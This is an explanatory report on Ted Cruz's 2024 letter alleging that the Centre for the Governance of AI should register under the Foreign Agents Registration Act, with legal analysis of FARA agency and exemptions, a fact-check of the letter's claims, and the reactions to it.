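# Ted Cruz's 2024 letter on whether a British AI policy centre must register as a foreign agent

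## What did Cruz's letter say, and which organisation was it about?

On 21 November 2024 Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, wrote to Merrick Garland, then the US Attorney General, about foreign influence on American policy towards artificial intelligence. In the six-page letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) posted in full, Cruz argued that a British nonprofit was working to shape that policy without registering under the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA), which requires people who do political work for foreign interests to disclose it. The letter became public on 2 December, according to FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*.

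The letter is about the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit research organisation that grew out of the University of Oxford. It does not mention the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a separate London think tank that advises the British government on extreme risks. No Cruz letter about CLTR has come to light, nor has any statement by CLTR about FARA. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law's running list, *FARA Congressional Investigations Impacting Nonprofits*, covers letters since 2018 in which members of Congress raise FARA against nonprofits and others. Cruz appears there by name four times, in entries on the National Iranian American Council, American environmental groups, National Students for Justice in Palestine and GovAI, but CLTR is not on the list.

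### The law, the two organisations and the senator

FARA requires disclosure but does not ban any activity. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA)* (2024), people who do political or advocacy work in the United States for a foreign entity must register with the Department of Justice and report the relationship, their activities, and the money they receive and spend. The person who registers is the agent, and the entity they work for is the "foreign principal", which can be a government, party, company, nonprofit or individual. In December 2021, more than 450 active registrants represented about 750 foreign principals.

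The Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists four kinds of work, any of which requires an agent to register: engaging in "political activities" on the principal's behalf, acting as its publicist or political consultant, raising or handing out money in its interest, and representing it before US officials. Cruz's case against GovAI is based on "political activities".

GovAI studies how governments and companies should handle AI. Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founded it in 2018 as part of the university's Future of Humanity Institute, and it took over from two earlier groups at Yale and Oxford. It left the university in 2021 and became an independent nonprofit; the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* dates this to June. GovAI says it focuses mainly on the threats that general-purpose AI systems may pose to security. Its researchers publish papers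 and advise governments, and it runs fellowships for people entering the field.

GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) put the team at 25 people and 2023 spending at $3.9 million, and named Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, as the largest funder to date. GovAI had become independent of Oxford but was not a fully separate legal entity, because a charity called Effective Ventures acted as its fiscal sponsor. In 2024 GovAI was leaving that arrangement and setting up separate entities in Britain and the United States. Cruz cites the public register entries for both.

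CLTR does different work from GovAI. It describes itself as an independent think tank "in the heart of Whitehall", London's government district, with a mission to make the world more resilient to extreme risks. The EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* lists its fields as AI, biosecurity and how governments manage risk more broadly. The two organisations do have contacts in common. GovAI's profile page *Jess Whittlestone* lists CLTR's head of AI policy as a GovAI affiliate, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) names both organisations among those whose researchers the British government had in mind for the San Francisco conference that Cruz objected to. But CLTR is one of more than forty organisations named there, alongside RAND, Stanford and Hugging Face. Cruz's complaint is about GovAI, which was organising the conference jointly with the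 government.

Cruz wrote as ranking member of the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science and Transportation, which means the most senior member from the minority party. Republicans had won the Senate earlier that month, and he was in line to become the committee's chairman in January. The attorney general, to whom he sent the letter, had about two months left in office. FedScoop noted that Cruz shared the incoming administration's wish to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. Some of the groundwork for the letter was done before the election. According to the footnotes, the drafters last looked up GovAI's company registrations on 10 October.

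### The argument

Cruz begins by arguing that European governments have spent years imposing "heavy-handed regulation" on American internet technology and have now started to regulate inside the United States as well. His example is a conference in San Francisco on 21 and 22 November, led by the UK AI Safety Institute and co-hosted by GovAI. The institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, is a British government body that tests advanced AI models. Cruz calls it Britain's "AI regulator".

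The organisers describe the event more narrowly. At a summit in Seoul earlier in 2024, 16 AI companies had agreed to publish safety frameworks, which explain how each company will deal with the most severe risks from its models. They had also agreed to stop developing or deploying a model if they could not reduce its risks enough. The UK government's *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit* describes the conference as a place for those companies to share ideas on how to carry out these commitments. The AI Security Institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* adds that it was invite-only, for about 100 people. The conference opened on the date Cruz put on his letter and ended ten days before the letter came out.

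Cruz then argues that "safety" is a pretext for controlling speech. He says certain "technocrats and academics" define the risks of AI as disinformation, bias and harm to the environment, then ask for enforceable standards that would let unelected officials supervise developers and censor code and AI-generated material they dislike. He supports this by quoting the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had warned of "epidemics of automated fake news", and the EU commissioner Věra Jourová, who had compared AI disinformation in elections to an "atomic bomb". He cites the EU's AI Act of May 2024 and the founding of the UK institute as examples of what such warnings lead to.

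Cruz sees the same thing at home in Biden's October 2023 executive order and in the guidance that followed from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards. One NIST document is meant to help developers limit misinformation and hate speech, among other things. Cruz says a federal cybersecurity agency used the same concerns to justify censoring Americans during the 2020 election and the pandemic.

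Cruz also objects that the Biden administration was coordinating with Britain and the EU without explicit direction from Congress. He cites two agreements. In April 2024 the United States and Britain signed a memorandum of understanding to align how they evaluate AI models, and Cruz says the administration had not given Congress the text. In September the United States signed an AI treaty drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and the administration had not sent it to the Senate for ratification. Cruz adds that the EU had opened an office in San Francisco and that the UK institute was about to open one.

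Cruz had already accused GovAI of failing to register in the opening paragraph, citing its public comments, its appearance before a Senate forum and its lobbying in Washington, as well as the conference. The passages on censorship and Congress don't mention GovAI. Cruz returns to it halfway through the letter, as an example of foreign organisations that influence American AI policy without "complying with U.S. law". The link between the long passage on censorship and GovAI is weak. Cruz says that GovAI "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy" because its website mentions unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. GovAI does list them, as part of a broader set of risks on which it supports research in addition to its main work on security.

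Cruz alleges that GovAI is foreign and that it does political work in the United States. On the first point, he writes that GovAI is organised and mainly based in the UK, that its American branch is a "shell subsidiary" with a virtual office, and that most of its officers and directors are foreign citizens. GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, lives in the UK, and the organisation has "research collaborations" with the UK AI Safety Institute.

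Cruz concludes from this that GovAI "qualifies as a 'principal of a foreign agent'". The phrase is odd because the Act requires the agent to register. If GovAI is the principal, someone else should be registering, and if it is the agent, Cruz never says outright who its principal is. ICNL takes the passage to mean that GovAI, as a UK-based organisation, is itself the foreign principal. An earlier letter from Cruz's office, about environmental groups, has nearly the same paragraph with the same quotations from the statute. That letter concerned American groups with alleged connections to China, so a reader could tell who was supposedly acting for whom.

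On the second part Cruz attributes six activities to GovAI:

- Co-hosting the San Francisco conference with the UK AI Safety Institute. Cruz describes its subject as "a new global regulatory framework" and points out that it was to start on the day when a meeting of several countries' AI safety institutes, with US officials present, ended in the same city.
- Sending public comments to the US government, that is, answering agencies' open requests for views on AI policy. GovAI's annual report lists several. In one of them, to NIST in February 2024, Schuett, Koessler and Anderljung (2024) introduce GovAI as "a nonprofit based in Oxford, UK".
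- Speaking before the Senate AI Insight Forum, a series of sessions in 2023 at which senators heard from outside experts. The speaker was the economist Anton Korinek, on what advanced AI may do to the labour market.
- Lobbying policymakers in Washington in person. Cruz's source is again the annual report, in which GovAI writes that Garfinkel and Markus Anderljung, its head of policy, "met with" policymakers there.
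- Helping to shape NIST AI 800-1, a draft guide for developers on keeping powerful models from misuse. Cruz is more careful here and says only that GovAI "seems to have" done so, since the draft cites its work several times.
- Belonging to the consortium of outside organisations around the US AI Safety Institute, which GovAI joined in January 2024.

Much of this was already public, often because GovAI had published it, so the letter revealed little new about GovAI's activities, though that does not settle whether FARA applies. Cruz added the claim that FARA covered these activities. The letter quotes a definition of "political activities" that includes anything a person intends or expects to influence US officials, or any section of the American public, on US policy. Advice to a federal agency fits that definition easily enough. Cruz says in a footnote that none of the Act's exemptions applies,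 including the one for academic work, and concludes that GovAI "should register".

Cruz ends the letter by warning that the United States will fall behind in the race to lead AI innovation if the administration ties American AI policy to foreign agendas. China, he says, is building its own AI ecosystems instead of burdening developers with rules. He also argues that European rules would bring European censorship, citing the EU's action against X, Elon Musk's social network. At the very least, he writes, Americans have "a right to know" which foreign actors are trying to impose such rules on American companies. This is the point in the letter closest to FARA's purpose, since a disclosure law can do little more than inform the public.

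### What Cruz asked for, and what the press release said

Cruz asked Garland for three sets of material by 12 December 2024, three weeks after the date of the letter and ten days after its publication:

1. documents sufficient to show when GovAI first registered as an agent of a foreign principal;
2. all documents and communications between the Justice Department and GovAI about FARA registration since 1 January 2023;
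3. all communications with GovAI or other "foreign counterparts" under "Justice AI", a department initiative for which Cruz cites a speech that Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco gave at Oxford in February 2024.

The first request is a little strange, since Cruz had already said that GovAI never registered. Presumably he wanted the department to confirm it. The second could have produced new information, such as whether GovAI had ever asked the department for advice on registration, or whether the department had ever contacted GovAI about it. The third is broader and covers the department's own dealings with foreigners on AI.

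In the letter, Cruz requests material to "assist my investigation" into whether foreign entities are engaging in political activities to influence US AI policy. He does not ask the Justice Department to investigate GovAI or to enforce the Act against it. The Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, describes the letter differently. Its subheading says the letter urges a "DOJ probe", and its first sentence says Cruz requested that the department investigate whether foreign organisations had failed to register.

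The Senate Commerce Committee's release makes a weaker legal claim than the letter. Cruz told Garland that GovAI had not registered despite activities "requiring registration", while the committee wrote that groups doing such work "must generally register" and that GovAI did not appear to have done so. The committee also wrote that the letter warned of harm to Texas's technology industry, but the letter does not mention Texas.

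Other accounts also differ on whether Cruz asked for an investigation or for information. Martin Coulter of Reuters reported that Cruz had urged US officials to investigate whether European governments had tried to unduly influence American AI law, and the law firm Wiley titled its client alert *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (2024). FedScoop wrote that Cruz was seeking information from the department to help with a probe, and ICNL described the letter as a request for documents. FedScoop and ICNL are correct about the text of the letter, in which Cruz asserted a violation, announced his own investigation and asked the department for its files.

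## Does FARA require an organisation like GovAI to register?

FARA probably does not require GovAI to register for most of the activities Cruz lists. The act could well treat GovAI's American corporation, or the staff who speak for GovAI in Washington, as agents of the British organisation, but an exemption that Cruz never mentions would probably excuse them from registering. It would not excuse GovAI if it had put on the San Francisco conference because the British government asked it to.

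FARA requires anyone to register who acts as the agent of a foreign principal, does covered work in the United States, and has no exemption. Under the statute, which the Justice Department's *FARA Index and Act* gives in full, a wilful violation can bring up to five years in prison. GovAI's British company is a foreign principal because it is organised abroad. Comments to NIST and talks with Senate staff are "political activities", and therefore covered work, if the people involved mean to influence policy. It is harder to determine whether there is an agency relationship and whether an exemption applies.

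### How Cruz quoted the definition of an agent

Under the statute, an agent can be a foreign principal's "agent, representative, employee, or servant", or anyone else who acts "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of one. The definition also covers people who take orders from an intermediary, if a foreign principal supervises, directs or controls any of the intermediary's activities, or finances or subsidises any of them "in whole or in major part".

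Cruz's quotation of FARA, in the letter the Senate Commerce Committee posted, omits the words "of a person any of". He tells Garland that organisations must register if they do political work for a foreign principal and their own activities are "directed, controlled, financed, or subsidized" by it. The omission makes the quoted phrase describe the agent, when in the statute it describes an intermediary between the agent and the foreign principal.

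The difference between Cruz's wording and the statute's matters most for groups that depend on foreign grants. Cruz's wording would require a nonprofit to register if it got most of its money from a foreign foundation and did political work in the foundation's interests, even if the foundation had never asked it to do anything. Under the statute, someone still has to order, request, direct or control the work. The clause covers, for example, a lobbyist hired by an American trade group that a foreign company pays for. The Justice Department reads it the same way. A footnote in its May 2020 guidance, *The Scope of Agency Under FARA*, describes the go-between as the principal's "intermediary", though the guidance leaves open how broadly the clause applies.

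Cruz makes no claim about GovAI's funding, so he gains nothing from the shortened quotation. A claim about funding would not have helped him much, because GovAI's largest funder, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), is American and so not a foreign principal. Funding from a foreign government would matter more. The guidance cites a 2019 opinion in which the department told an American organisation to register when a foreign government supplied 30 to 50 percent of its funding and its advocacy also served that country's interests.

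### Principal or agent?

The main legal difficulty in the letter is still the phrase "principal of a foreign agent", since a principal has no duty to register. The argument can be repaired in two ways. Wiley's *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* in effect splits GovAI in two and treats the American branch as the agent, because people abroad direct and control it. If GovAI is instead the principal, as in ICNL's reading, the agents are whoever represents it in the United States, such as staff who meet officials, and Cruz named the wrong party.

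Wiley's version depends on the British organisation controlling the American one, and Cruz offers little evidence that it does. His footnotes cite a Massachusetts record for "Centre for the Governance of AI, Inc.", a British company registration, and an advertisement for virtual offices on Broadway in New York. For the claim that most officers and directors are foreign citizens, he cites only the British register, which is evidence about the British company. He cites nothing on who appoints the American corporation's directors or approves its work.

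The department has since considered a case where that evidence was plentiful. On 9 June 2025, the Justice Department (2025) issued an advisory opinion (a written answer to someone who asks whether their work requires registration) about an American nonprofit with a foreign sister company. The foreign company appointed one of the nonprofit's directors every year. The board had no quorum without that director, who could also dismiss the other directors at will and block changes to the bylaws. The department concluded that the foreign company controlled the nonprofit, and that the nonprofit was therefore its agent. It also used the go-between clause, in its proper sense, to find that the nonprofit's chief executive was an agent.

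Wiley's version also has a timing problem. Cruz takes the public comments, the Senate appearance and the Washington meetings from an annual report covering 2023 and the first quarter of 2024, when GovAI still operated under a fiscal sponsor. If the American corporation took over only later in 2024, it cannot have been the agent for any of these activities. Cruz's description of the corporation as a mere shell also weakens Wiley's version, because a shell does no lobbying. ICNL's version avoids both problems but doesn't support Cruz's conclusion that GovAI itself should register.

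### When does a request make someone an agent?

For people who are not employees, agency often depends on the word "request". The leading decision is *Attorney General v. Irish Northern Aid Committee* (1982), from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. The committee, an American group, had registered in 1971 under threat of enforcement and named a committee in Belfast as its principal. The attorney general sued, arguing that the real principal was the Irish Republican Army. The American committee replied that agency requires control by the principal.

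The judges disagreed. They reasoned that control matters in ordinary agency law because an agent can bind the principal, but FARA exists to inform the public, so a looser connection can be enough. They also warned against reading "request" too broadly and placed it "somewhere between a command and a plea". Americans who sent food and clothing to Italian earthquake victims did not become agents of Italy, but a person whom a foreign principal picks out and asks to do something specific might well become its agent.

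The department's 2020 guidance builds on this decision. Officials look at whether the principal approached particular people, how specific the request was, and whether payment or threats came with it. They also consider whether the person had their own reasons to act, whether they already held the view they were advocating, and how close and regular the relationship was. Under the guidance, the principal must have some power over the agent, or the agent must feel some obligation to act. Agreeing with a foreign government, or being persuaded by one, is not enough. A contract or payment isn't necessary, but Covington's *FARA A Guide for the Perplexed* (2026) calls both strong evidence of agency.

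In practice the department has sometimes required much less. ICNL's *FARA Advisory Opinions Impacting Nonprofits* describes a December 2023 opinion on an American nonprofit working on atrocity crimes. The nonprofit planned to train a foreign government's police and judges and give that government information, without payment and with full discretion over what to share. The department decided that this made the nonprofit an agent, and that it therefore had to register for its separate submissions to US officials, even though the foreign government was not involved in them. Yet in May that year the Justice Department (2023) had told another nonprofit, which planned to write to Congress supporting closer security ties with a foreign country, that it need not register. That nonprofit was acting on its own initiative, although the foreign government would pay for some of the trips it organised,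 according to FARA.us' *FARA Advisory Opinion Index*. The two opinions are hard to reconcile, and a group with "research collaborations" with a foreign government body, as Cruz says of GovAI, could be told either that it must register or that it need not.

### The exemptions

Cruz says no exemption applies, but he discusses only the scholastic one and cites the wrong title of the US Code for it. He is right about how the Justice Department reads that exemption. The statute exempts people engaged "only" in genuine religious, scholastic, academic, scientific or artistic work. A regulation withdraws the exemption from agents who engage in political activities for their foreign principal, as Inside Political Law's *DOJ Releases FARA Advisory Opinions That Scrutinize Nonprofit Activity* (2022) explains.

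Pavla Ovtchinnikova and a co-author object that the statute contains no such limit. They think the exemption makes more sense if it covers political activities that serve academic ends, since people who do nothing registrable need no exemption. That is a fair point about the text, but the exemption still has a use under the regulation, because FARA also covers non-political work such as publicity. In July 2023, for example, the department excused a person helping with interfaith events who would otherwise have had to register as a publicity agent.

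The opinion that Cruz cites, dated 12 June 2023, supports him on the scholastic exemption but has little else in common with GovAI's case. It concerned an American nonprofit that taught language courses and wanted money from a foreign association funded by a foreign government. According to FARA.us, the funding terms required the nonprofit to convey "a current image" of the country and link historical topics to current issues. The department accepted that several of the activities were academic, but held that others were political and that the nonprofit could not use the exemption. Foreign government money and a contract with conditions had already made the nonprofit an agent, and Cruz does not allege that GovAI has either.

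The lobbying exemption, which Cruz doesn't discuss, covers agents of foreign individuals, companies and nonprofits who have lobbied and registered under the Lobbying Disclosure Act instead. Agents of governments and political parties cannot use it. FARA.us' *DOJ Publishes 14 New Advisory Opinions* traces the split to 1995, when Congress decided that representatives of private foreign interests should disclose their work under the lobbying law and that FARA should cover those who work for governments and parties. The registration must be for the right client. The Justice Department refused the exemption to an American nonprofit with a foreign grant because the nonprofit had not filed a registration for the grantor. Cruz doesn't say whether GovAI or anyone acting for it had such a registration, which he would have needed to know before ruling the exemption out.

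The more serious omission is section 613(d)(2), which exempts political work "not serving predominantly a foreign interest". Under the current regulation, this generally means that no foreign government or political party directs the work and that the work does not directly promote their interests. Wiley's *DOJ Issues Several New FARA Advisory Opinions on Registration Triggers and Exemptions* (2023) summarises an opinion dated 20 June 2023, eight days after the one Cruz cites, about a foreign trade association whose own officers planned to lobby in the United States. The department said that the association and its officers were agents of its foreign member companies, but exempted them because no government directed the work or stood to benefit directly.

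The nonprofit in the June 2025 opinion also qualified, and on Wiley's reading it looks much like GovAI's American branch. It published reports recommending policy changes for governments and online platforms, sent them to officials, occasionally met with officials and relied on private donations. The department found that the nonprofit's work was political, but that it advanced the nonprofit's own aims, dealt entirely with harms in the United States and served no foreign government.

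I would not lean too hard on that opinion.

The department limited the June opinion to the facts in front of it. Inside Political Law's *DOJ Posts Then Takes Down Seventeen New Advisory Opinions* (2025) describes how officials quietly published a batch of opinions that autumn and then removed them. The batch included the June opinion, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA's Reach*. The firm also points out that the regulation refers to the commercial, industrial or financial operations of a "foreign corporation". The department has usually let agents of foreign nonprofits use the exemption anyway, but in May 2025 it relied partly on that wording to deny the exemption to an employee of an intergovernmental body.

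GovAI's concern with worldwide risks could also count against it. In October 2024 the department refused the exemption to a consultant for a foreign clean-energy nonprofit, who had argued that the work would benefit people everywhere. Officials said the work served American interests only incidentally and also appeared to promote a foreign government's interests.

A rule the department proposed on 2 January 2025 would make this kind of weighing official. Officials would consider all the circumstances and decide whether foreign interests, including private ones, outweigh domestic ones. That would make the exemption harder for GovAI's agents to claim, although the proposal would also confirm that agents of non-commercial bodies can use it. Morrison Foerster described the proposal as "in regulatory limbo" around the end of 2025, but thought the department was already applying its approach. FARA.us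 disagrees, and in *DOJ Sort Of Releases Six New FARA Advisory Opinions* it reads the 2025 opinions as a return to the older question of whether a foreign government is involved. The June opinion fits that reading better, since a nonprofit under complete foreign control still qualified.

### Three cases

Suppose a GovAI director who lives in London flies to Washington to meet Senate staff. Working for a British organisation is enough for agency, even without evidence of a request. The outcome would then depend on what the director wanted from the meeting and whether he or she spoke for GovAI or only as an individual scholar. The threshold is low. In January 2022 the department told a foreign university's vice president of government relations to register, though the university received no money from its government. A director who urged a policy on GovAI's behalf would probably be an agent,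 and would need either a lobbying registration or the exemption in section 613(d)(2) to avoid registering under FARA. The trade association's officers qualified for that exemption in 2023, but they were serving commercial interests, so a nonprofit director's claim to it is less certain.

A US employee of the American corporation who files a comment with NIST is in a stronger position. The comment is plainly political activity, but the employee works for an American body, so the case depends on who controls that body. The bylaws would matter, as would evidence of who assigned the comment, who approved it and whose name was on it. If the American board decided for itself what to send, there may be no foreign principal. If the London office decided, the employee is probably an agent through the go-between clause, with a good claim to the exemption that the department granted in June 2025. Cruz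 doesn't say so, but a Massachusetts corporation whose principal place of business is really in Britain is itself a foreign principal, so his point about the virtual office could matter here.

A comment to NIST might still fall under FARA if it were drafted in Britain. Covington's *DOJ Releases New FARA Advisory Opinions Affecting Digital Media Platforms* (2023) notes that the department reads the Act's geographical reach broadly. When the department excused a foreign foundation's consultant in September 2024, it relied on both the work and the audience being outside the United States, but a comment to NIST has an American audience.

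The conference is the case in which GovAI itself could be the agent. The UK AI Safety Institute is part of the British government, so if GovAI co-hosted at its request, the principal would be a government. The answer depends on who proposed the event, who set the agenda, whether the institute paid GovAI or gave it instructions, and whether GovAI felt free to refuse. If both organisations wanted the conference and divided up the work, they would look like partners, but GovAI might still have to register. In October 2024 the department told an American nonprofit to register over a conference abroad that it planned to co-host with a foreign research institute, because the agreement obliged the nonprofit to pay for American policymakers to attend. FARA.us criticises the department for ignoring the difference between collaborating with someone and working for them.

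Registration would also require an activity that FARA covers. The conference dealt with companies' voluntary safety commitments, so it is less obviously an attempt to change American policy than a comment to NIST. But Cruz quoted only half of the definition of "political activities". The other half covers attempts to influence Americans about a foreign government's "political or public interests, policies, or relations", which better describes a conference promoting Britain's approach to AI safety.

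If both elements were present, GovAI would have had to register. The lobbying exemption does not cover agents of governments, the exemption in section 613(d)(2) does not cover political work that a government directs, and the Justice Department would not apply the scholastic exemption to political activities. But Cruz never alleges that the institute asked GovAI to do anything. The correspondence between the institute and GovAI would show whether it did, but Cruz asked the Justice Department for its own files instead.

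## How accurate were the claims, and how did GovAI and others respond?

Cruz is right about most of what GovAI did but mislabels several of its activities. GovAI did send comments to US agencies, meet policymakers and co-host the conference. But the documents in his footnotes don't support his descriptions of the meetings as lobbying, the conference as a discussion of regulation, or GovAI's research as left-wing social policy. The table gives a verdict on the main factual claims in the letter, as posted by the Senate Commerce Committee.

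| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| GovAI sent comments to US agencies | Supported |
| GovAI spoke before the Senate AI Insight Forum | Supported |
| GovAI belongs to the US AI Safety Institute's consortium | Supported |
| GovAI has "research collaborations" with the UK AI Safety Institute | Supported |
| GovAI staff "personally lobbied" policymakers in Washington | Partly supported |
| GovAI "seems to have" helped shape NIST AI 800-1 | Partly supported |
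| Companies will have to treat NIST AI 800-1 as a "regulatory framework" | Not supported |
| The San Francisco conference was about "a new global regulatory framework" | Not supported |
| The UK AI Safety Institute is Britain's "AI regulator" | Not supported |
| GovAI "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy" | Not supported |

### Lobbying and advice

For the lobbying claim, Cruz cites page 24 of GovAI's annual report, but that page contains staff biographies, and the Washington meetings are described on page 10. GovAI calls them "in-person engagement" there, never uses the word "lobbying", and doesn't say whom its staff met or what they asked for. The report shows only that the meetings took place, though Cruz's word will seem fair to anyone who thinks policy groups meet officials in order to lobby them.

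The written advice is easier to check, because GovAI lists it by title. Its researchers wrote to the White House science office about national priorities for AI, to a Commerce Department agency about AI accountability, and to NIST about its duties under Biden's executive order. The list also includes Korinek's statement to the Senate forum. Korinek is a professor at the University of Virginia, and GovAI's core team includes academics it does not employ. But GovAI counts the statement as its own policy advice, so Cruz had good reason to do the same.

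His claim about NIST AI 800-1 is harder to judge. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, by Schuett, Williams and colleagues, contains the comments GovAI sent NIST on the draft, but NIST had already published the draft by then. GovAI could have influenced it earlier, through its comments on the executive order or through its research papers. Cruz relies on the papers, which he says the draft cites "multiple times". Citations would show that NIST's staff had read GovAI's work and found it useful, which is a mild form of influence that most researchers hope for.

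Cruz also writes that the document "is expected to act as a regulatory framework", without saying who expects this. NIST described the contents as "voluntary best practices" in its announcement of the second draft, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Companies can come to feel they must follow voluntary guidance, and perhaps Cruz feared this, but he doesn't make that argument.

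### What GovAI works on

The claim about left-wing social policy is the weakest in the letter. Cruz's footnote uses a link created to highlight part of GovAI's "About" page, from the heading "Our Focus" to the words "could pose in the future". That passage contradicts Cruz, because in it GovAI calls security threats the "central focus" of its research. Unemployment and inequality come up only in the next paragraph.

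GovAI's output fits its own description of its work better than it fits Cruz's. It hired its first staff researcher on labour automation only during the period that the annual report covers. One of its submissions to the US government dealt with access to export-controlled AI chips through cloud services, which is usually a concern of people worried about China. Korinek does lead GovAI's work on the economics of AI and talked to senators about jobs, so the topic is part of GovAI's work, but not the main part.

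Cruz also rewrites one of GovAI's research questions, on how governments can "use their regulatory toolboxes" to make developers and users of AI behave responsibly. He says GovAI develops material to help governments do this, and adds in brackets that the aim is "ostensibly" to reduce inequality, a link GovAI's page does not make.

Cruz could have made a better case from GovAI's annual report, which highlights the paper *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper, by Anderljung and colleagues, some of them from outside GovAI, discusses licences for developers of the most advanced models and enforcement powers for supervisors. These are close to the "enforceable standards" Cruz objects to, so someone who opposes AI regulation as strongly as he does has real grounds for disagreeing with GovAI.

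### The institute and the conference

Cruz calls the UK AI Safety Institute a regulator on the first page of the letter. On the second, he cites *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), in which the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". The department added that the institute would not certify any AI system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one.

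The phrase Cruz did quote from that paper, about building the "sociotechnical infrastructure" for governing advanced AI, is a fair choice, because the government wanted the institute's research to inform policy in Britain and abroad, and a body can influence rules without making them. The paper also partly supports his complaint that talk of AI safety extends to speech, since the institute planned to test models for large-scale disinformation, bias and effects on democracy. It also planned to test whether models could help with cyberattacks and weapons, and to look for signs that humans could lose control of them.

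But none of the twelve topics in the AI Security Institute's call for submissions for the San Francisco event is about disinformation, bias or speech. The topics include how companies should test their models, decide which risks are intolerable, and stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. A few of the questions come close to regulation, such as who should set the risk thresholds and what companies should tell governments but not the public.

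The institute said the purpose of the event was "the design and implementation of frontier AI safety frameworks". Cruz described it as "the design and implementation of a new global regulatory framework". His wording presented the companies' own documents as a single set of rules.

Cruz was right that foreign governments were on the guest list. In October 2024, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology named organisations including the UK institute, the EU's AI Office, a British defence laboratory and three American agencies, among them the cybersecurity agency that Cruz accuses of censorship. In an earlier reply, the department said the main audience was company employees working on the safety commitments, followed by researchers in related fields.

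### Reactions in December 2024

GovAI answered the letter in two sentences, which FedScoop and Coulter of Reuters both printed. A spokesperson said that GovAI was aware of Cruz's request and would cooperate fully with the authorities if required. The spokesperson also called GovAI "a strictly independent organisation" committed to operating responsibly and transparently. GovAI did not say whether it thought FARA applied to it, and it did not dispute any of Cruz's factual claims, even those its own website contradicts. The reply was cautious, which was sensible for an organisation that might have to deal with the Justice Department.

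Calling GovAI "independent" responds to Cruz's suggestion that it serves British interests, but its ties to the British government went beyond "research collaborations". According to its annual report, GovAI wrote memos for British policymakers in 2023 and lent staff to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which set up the institute. Anderljung had worked at the Cabinet Office on secondment the year before. When members of the public asked how to attend the San Francisco conference, the department gave them a GovAI email address.

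These facts bear on how close and regular the relationship between Britain and GovAI was, which matters under the Justice Department's test for agency, but they don't show that Britain directed what GovAI did in Washington. Cruz didn't use any of them in his letter, although they were already public.

The collaborations were on technical subjects. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes joint work with the institute on "safety cases", which are structured, evidence-based arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. One example sets out how a developer could argue that its model is too weak at hacking to add much risk. In the same report, Garfinkel listed more work tailored to US policymakers among the plans for 2025, so the letter doesn't seem to have deterred GovAI from US policy work.

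The Justice Department did not immediately respond when FedScoop asked about the letter and whether it planned to reply, and NIST had no immediate comment on Cruz's criticism of American cooperation with Britain and the EU. Transformer (2024), a weekly newsletter about AI, gave the letter one sentence in an issue that led with OpenAI's o1 model. That sentence quoted the line about left-wing social policy but left out Cruz's qualifier "seemingly".

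FedScoop, Reuters and Transformer quoted no AI researcher, nonprofit lawyer or British official on the letter. There is no public record of a response from CLTR, which Cruz did not mention. The relevant criticism mostly predates the letter and comes from people who object to FARA itself.

### The civil-liberties case against FARA

ICNL tracks congressional FARA letters and works on the Act's effects on civil liberties. Critics of the Act complain mainly that its definitions are broad enough to cover ordinary nonprofit work. A request from a foreign partner and a meeting with a Senate aide can be enough to raise the question of whether a nonprofit must register. The Justice Department's 2023 opinion on the atrocity-crimes nonprofit suggests that this criticism has some merit.

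A small nonprofit that can't afford a specialist lawyer might reasonably decide that it is safer not to work with foreigners at all, even if the exemptions cover most harmless cases.

Critics also object to the label "foreign agent". In Cruz's defence, registration requires disclosure but does not restrict what a group can argue for. But few research organisations want to be known to officials or donors as foreign agents, and a senator's public accusation can do some of the damage before anyone has decided whether the law applies. Of the letters that ICNL lists up to the end of 2024, Cruz's letter about GovAI is the only one alleging British influence, and most of the others concern alleged ties to countries such as China, Iran and Qatar.

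A stronger argument for disclosure than Cruz's is that GovAI decides for itself what to reveal, whereas a registered agent has much less choice. GovAI's annual report leaves out which American policymakers its staff met, and one of its large donors in 2023 was anonymous, though nothing suggests that this donor is foreign. People who care about who shapes AI rules could reasonably want GovAI to disclose what a registered agent must. They would presumably want the same from American groups, however, and FARA cannot give them that.

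### Letters from Congress

The best-supported complaint is that members of Congress invoke FARA against groups they already oppose. ICNL lists 28 letters from January 2018 through the one about GovAI, not counting those from two investigations by the House Natural Resources Committee. Half are about nonprofits, student associations or religious bodies, and most of the rest are about media outlets or individuals. Republicans sent most of the 28. One of the committee's investigations, into whether four environmental organisations should register, began in 2018 and ended when Democrats took over the committee in 2019. The committee started another in 2023, when Republicans again controlled the House.

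Cruz had used FARA in this way before. In January 2020 he and two other Republican senators asked the Justice Department to investigate the National Iranian American Council. Cruz and Comer (2023) wrote to Garland about five American environmental groups and funders. Most of their evidence concerned the Natural Resources Defense Council. They said that both directors of its China programme were former Communist Party officials and that it cooperated with Chinese government agencies. They also cited a $2.9 million grant for work on China's power sector, but it came from an American foundation, so it is not evidence of Chinese funding.

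The 2023 letter has more evidence of a foreign government's involvement than the GovAI letter but draws a weaker conclusion. Cruz and Comer wrote that some environmental groups were "likely" acting as foreign agents and asked the department to clarify their status. They also asked for documents on the groups' financial relationships with Chinese officials and businesses. Fifteen months later, Cruz told Garland outright that GovAI should register, but did not ask for any information about its finances.

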